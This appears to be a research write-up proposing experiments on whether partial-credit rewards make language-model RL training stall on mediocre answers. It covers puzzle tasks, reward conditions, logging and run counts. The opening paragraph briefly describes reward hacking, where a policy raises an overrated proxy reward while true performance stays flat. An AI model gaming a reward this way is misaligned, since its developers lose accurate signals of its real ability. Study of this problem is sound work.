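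A learned reward rarely leaves a policy on a completely flat plateau. In the hand-worked simulation, the reward variance falls to about 0.00016 because nearly every sample earns exactly 0.8. If a reward model scored many equally mediocre answers with errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the variance among those answers alone would be 0.0025, about 15 times as high. The policy could then keep raising the proxy reward by moving towards the mediocre answers that the reward model overrates. The ground truth reward would stay flat while the proxy reward rose, as in reward hacking, even if the policy had first stalled.

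## How to run a test that could decide the question

None of the language-model experiments on partial credit tracked the probability of known best answers during training while separately varying the starting odds and the reward for mediocre answers. A team could do this with a model of about 4 billion parameters and a task it fully controls.

### Step 1: Choose a task with known best answers

A program must be able to sort every answer into best, mediocre or bad. The team must also be able to write out the best answers, so it can calculate their probability even when the model never produces them.

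The Manufactoria puzzles that Sun and colleagues used meet both conditions. Each puzzle asks for a program that accepts tapes containing a given colour pattern. The best answer is a program that passes every test, and a standard string-matching method produces one for each pattern. The mediocre answer is the program that rejects every tape, which is easy to recognise and the same for every puzzle. All other programs count as bad. Because the puzzles are new to the model, the team controls the model's initial odds of producing each kind of answer.

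To make the probabilities easier to measure, the prompt should fix the names and order of a program's parts, so that each puzzle has only a few correct answers. The model should also answer without reasoning first, as Qwen3-1.7B did in the two-constraint runs by Shang and colleagues. Otherwise, the probability of an answer is a sum over all the reasoning that could precede it.

A second version of the task can test the effect of overlapping features. Here the mediocre answer is a program that checks for all but the last colour of the pattern, so it shares most of its text with the best answer. If the analysis of shared openings is right, the model should stall on the first version and stall much less, or not at all, on the second. Similarity already matters in these puzzles. Sun and colleagues first trained models on one of two other puzzle families of similar difficulty, matching repeated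 patterns or comparing numbers, and only practice at matching patterns carried over to the target puzzles.

### Step 2: Set the starting odds

The team then fine-tunes the model on a mixture of best, mediocre and bad programs, using puzzles that it will not use for reinforcement learning. It needs two initial policies:

- Unfavourable odds: 1% best, 70% mediocre and 29% bad, as in the three-answer example.
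- Favourable odds: 1% best, 1% mediocre and 98% bad.

The best answers are equally rare in both policies, so at the start about 47% of groups of 64 samples contain at least one. If only the policy with unfavourable odds stalls, a shortage of good samples at the start cannot be the reason. With favourable odds and separate scores, the best answer's score always rises fastest, so its probability never falls.

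A model could average 1% by always solving one puzzle in a hundred and never solving the rest. The team should therefore use the known answers to calculate the model's probability of solving each puzzle, and drop puzzles where it is far from 1%.

The supervised training should be light. *WinDOM* (2026), which trains small models to find elements on a screen, reports that a policy taken from saturated supervised training did not recover with additional GRPO steps. Such a rigid policy would look stalled under any reward. If the model also fails to learn when it starts with favourable odds, the team should suspect the supervised training first.

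### Step 3: Vary the mediocre reward

The team trains the policy with unfavourable odds on three rewards. The last two columns of the table give approximate predictions for three outputs with separate scores and exact gradients.

| Condition | Reward for best, mediocre, bad | Initial reward variance | Lowest probability of the best answer | Time until the best answer dominates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
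| Mediocre reward kept | 1, 0.8, 0 | 0.133 | 0.08% | 7,000 |
| Mediocre reward removed | 1, 0, 0 | 0.010 | 1% (never falls) | 80 |
| Matched control | 1, 0.8, 0.59 | 0.010 | 0.3% | 2,000 |

Removing the mediocre reward also cuts the initial reward variance, so the first two conditions differ in two ways. The control raises the reward for bad answers instead, which lowers the variance by the same amount. Mediocre answers still score above the average of 0.74, so the policy should still stall. If training speeds up only when the mediocre reward is removed, neither the lower variance nor the simple fact that the reward changed can explain the speedup.

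The policy with favourable odds needs only the first two rewards, which makes five conditions in all. The main runs should use RLOO without group normalisation, because GRPO can shift a policy towards common outputs even when random rewards favour no output on average.

The team should also split some of the runs that keep the mediocre reward. When the best answers have fallen to about 0.3% of samples, it should copy the model and continue training one copy on the same reward and the other with the mediocre reward removed. About 17% of groups of 64 samples still contain a best answer at that point, so the second copy has something to learn from. The staged run by Sun and colleagues lacked this comparison.

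### Step 4: Record what happens to the best answers

Average reward is not enough to identify a stall. Every 20 steps or so, the team should record four other quantities on a fixed set of puzzles:

- The log-probability of the known best answers, added up over all the correct programs for a puzzle. A fall from 1% to 0.08% is 2.5 nats.
- The shares of best, mediocre and bad answers among the samples.
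- The reward variance within each group, and the share of groups in which every reward is the same.
- The similarity between the gradients of the best answers and those of each class of samples.

The last quantity is the hardest to obtain, but a trial step can replace the full calculation. The team takes a very small plain gradient step using only the mediocre samples, with advantages computed from the whole group. It measures how the log-probability of the best answers changes, then restores the old parameters. It repeats this for the best samples and again for the bad ones. For small enough steps, the three changes add up to the effect of a full update, so they show which class is pushing the best answers down. Separate trial steps on samples from the same puzzle and from other puzzles would show how much of the push comes from each.

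### Step 5: Switch parts of the algorithm on and off

These runs need only the unfavourable odds, with the mediocre reward kept or removed.

Group normalisation should shorten the stall if the earlier calculations hold, but it seems to matter little in ordinary mathematics training. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) compared dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the whole batch's and not dividing at all, and found similar performance. A large effect in this test would therefore probably come from the intermediate reward.

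Varying the number of samples per prompt could show whether attraction or rarity causes the stall. The team could use 8, 32 and 96 samples while keeping the total number of answers per step fixed. Under RLOO the average update is then the same, so a stall caused by attraction should last about as long at all three settings. If the stall is much shorter with more samples per prompt, rarity was probably the main obstacle. Khatri and colleagues found that going from 8 to 32 samples per prompt, with the total fixed, left their training curves essentially unchanged.

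The weight λ on the penalty for drifting from the initial policy needs to be small. With the rewards in the table, the best answer is more probable than the mediocre one at the penalised optimum only if λ is below about 0.047, so 0.01 is low enough.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models a policy that first picks a strategy and then writes an answer. Without a penalty, the policy collapses onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start, whereas a vanishingly small penalty preserves the initial proportions among the strategies that survive. If the test removes the penalty, a correct program could therefore lose probability to a more common correct program even with no mediocre reward involved, so the log must record the total probability of all correct programs.

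### What would confirm or refute each claim

| Claim | Prediction for unfavourable odds | Refuting result |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Training draws the model towards common mediocre outputs | With the mediocre reward kept, the mediocre share rises from 70% to over 90% | The mediocre share does not rise, although mediocre answers score above average |
| (b) The attraction makes the best outputs rarer | The best answers lose probability while the average reward rises | Their probability holds steady or rises, or it falls just as far with the mediocre reward removed |
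| (c) The delay is long compared with a real budget | Best answers are still a minority after 1,000 steps and after ten times as many steps as training needs without the mediocre reward | They become the majority within twice as many steps as training needs without the mediocre reward |
| (d) Lowering the mediocre reward removes the delay | Best answers take over when the mediocre reward is removed but not in the matched control | Training without the mediocre reward stalls just as often, or the control is just as fast |

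The split runs give the clearest evidence. If the known best answers become less likely while reward rises, and this decline stops only in the copy without the mediocre reward, the mediocre reward must be responsible. A missing capability would not make the best answers less likely, and interference between puzzles that was unrelated to the mediocre reward would continue in both copies.

The results may also support only some of the claims. If the best answers become rarer in the first condition but training without the mediocre reward fails for lack of correct samples, (b) holds but (d) does not. If the model stalls on the reject-everything program but not on the nearly complete one, the theory carries over only where mediocre and best answers differ early.

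### How many runs

Repeated runs of reinforcement learning often give similar average scores. In *WinDOM*, three GRPO runs from the same checkpoint differed by at most 0.9 percentage points on each test. In *MLToolBench* (2026), which trains agents for machine-learning work, the scores from three runs of a 35-billion-parameter model from one supervised checkpoint had a standard deviation of 1.0 point.

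A stall is less predictable, as the all-or-nothing results with Qwen3-1.7B and the alphabet rule showed. A mean and a standard deviation describe such results badly, so the team should count the runs in which best answers become the majority and compare the counts with Fisher's exact test:

| Runs per condition | Successes in one condition | Successes in the other | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
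| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 12 | 5 | 0 | 0.04 |

Ten runs per condition are too few. If the true success rates are 50% and 0%, ten runs produce five or more successes only 62% of the time. Twelve runs raise this to 81%. Five conditions would then require 60 runs, and each of the two-constraint runs by Shang and colleagues used two H100 GPUs. Even if none of the 12 runs in a condition stalls, the true stall rate could be as high as 22%.

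Claim (b) needs fewer runs because log-probability is a continuous measure. For a difference Δ between two conditions and a standard deviation σ between runs, the usual formula for the number of runs per condition is

n = 2 (z_α + z_β)² σ² / Δ²,

where z_α and z_β are 1.96 and 0.84 for a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *What Broke & Why* applies such a formula to benchmark scores with a standard deviation of 5 points. It gives 16 runs for a difference of 5 points and about 99 for a difference of 2. The predicted fall in log-probability is much larger relative to the likely noise. If the standard deviation were 1 nat, four runs per condition would be enough to detect a difference of 2.5 nats, after allowing for the small sample.

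The team has to measure that standard deviation in a pilot, because noise in average scores may understate it. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) reports three GRPO runs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition mathematics. Accuracy per attempt ranged from 7.6% to 8.7%, but the share of problems solved within 256 attempts, which depends on rare correct answers, ranged from 43.3% to 47.8%. Error bars based on sampling the test questions can also be too small. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), training runs that used the same recipe with different seeds varied roughly twice as much as the sampling variation that such bars usually represent.

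The team should fix the tasks, the definition of success and the number of runs before it starts, and report every task it tries, so that others can see how common stalls are.

### Run length and model size

Researchers can sometimes predict a long run from a short one. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

to the success rate R on held-out mathematics problems. Here C is the computing power used, R₀ the initial success rate, A the eventual ceiling, C_mid the point at which half the gain has occurred, and B the steepness. They left out the earliest part of training, which made the fits more stable. Fits to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of an 8-billion-parameter run closely predicted the next 50,000. Three repeat runs put the margin of error on the ceiling at about 0.02.

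Cheng and colleagues tested such predictions more widely by fitting curves to the first 200 steps of training Qwen3-14B and comparing them with results up to step 350. The predictions held up well in mathematics but were less reliable in coding and planning. Cheng and colleagues also note that the plateau usually appears late in training, after most budgets would have run out.

These curves cannot be used to determine how long a stall lasts, because they have only one rise. A stalled run has two, first to the mediocre reward and later to the best one. Anyone who fitted a curve to the first rise in this test would put the ceiling near 0.8 and mistake the stall for the limit of the method. A fit to the long flat stretch in the staged run by Sun and colleagues would also have missed the jump that followed.

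The team should first measure how many steps the model needs without the mediocre reward, then run every condition for ten times that many steps or 1,000 steps, whichever is greater. The learning rate should stay constant after a short warm-up so that its decay cannot cause a plateau. A run that has not escaped the plateau by the end counts as stalled for that budget, even if it would have escaped later.

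Larger models give less noisy results. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which trains models to write code, the standard deviation across three seeds was about 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model and at most 0.5 for a 32-billion-parameter one. But a single large run can cost as much as many small ones, and measuring a stall that only some runs escape takes many runs. It therefore makes sense to do all 60 runs with the small model first, then repeat the two decisive conditions, with the mediocre reward kept and removed, on a model of 30 billion parameters or more. Four runs of each would be enough if every run stalled in one condition and none did in the other. The repeat is necessary because a larger model may share features between answers differently, which could weaken or deepen the stall.

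### What to do in the meantime

A developer considering partial credit should first estimate how often the model, before training, gives fully correct answers and how often it gives answers that would earn only partial credit. Sampling 64 answers to each of 200 training prompts, or 12,800 in total, is enough for this estimate. If the two kinds of answer are about equally common, partial credit is unlikely to do much harm. If partly correct answers are far more common but most batches still contain some fully correct ones, it is safer to reward only fully correct answers, or to keep partial credit small enough to stay below the average reward once correct answers appear. The developer should also read some of the partly correct answers. Any shortcut that would earn partial credit on every prompt, such as copying the input or printing a constant, should earn nothing.

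If no answer in the sample is fully correct, the true rate is probably below about 0.02%, and a full-correctness reward would give the model almost nothing to learn from. In that case, it is worth trying a staged reward, where the developer starts with partial credit and switches to rewarding only full correctness once nearly every batch contains a fully correct answer. The developer tracks the share of fully correct answers on a logarithmic scale, and should switch immediately if that share starts to fall while the partial-credit reward is still rising. Saving a checkpoint before the switch lets the developer go back if the model stops learning.

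For learned reward models, Shang and colleagues found that accuracy on their training prompts predicted results better than accuracy on a public benchmark. A developer can label preference pairs for a few hundred of those prompts and compute harm-aware accuracy from ten sampled answers to each. The same samples can be reused for every candidate reward model, so this adds little work compared with training. Because even this measure predicted results only weakly, it is better for discarding poor candidates than for choosing the best one. The developer can then train briefly with each of the two or three that remain and compare the results using an evaluation that none of them influenced.
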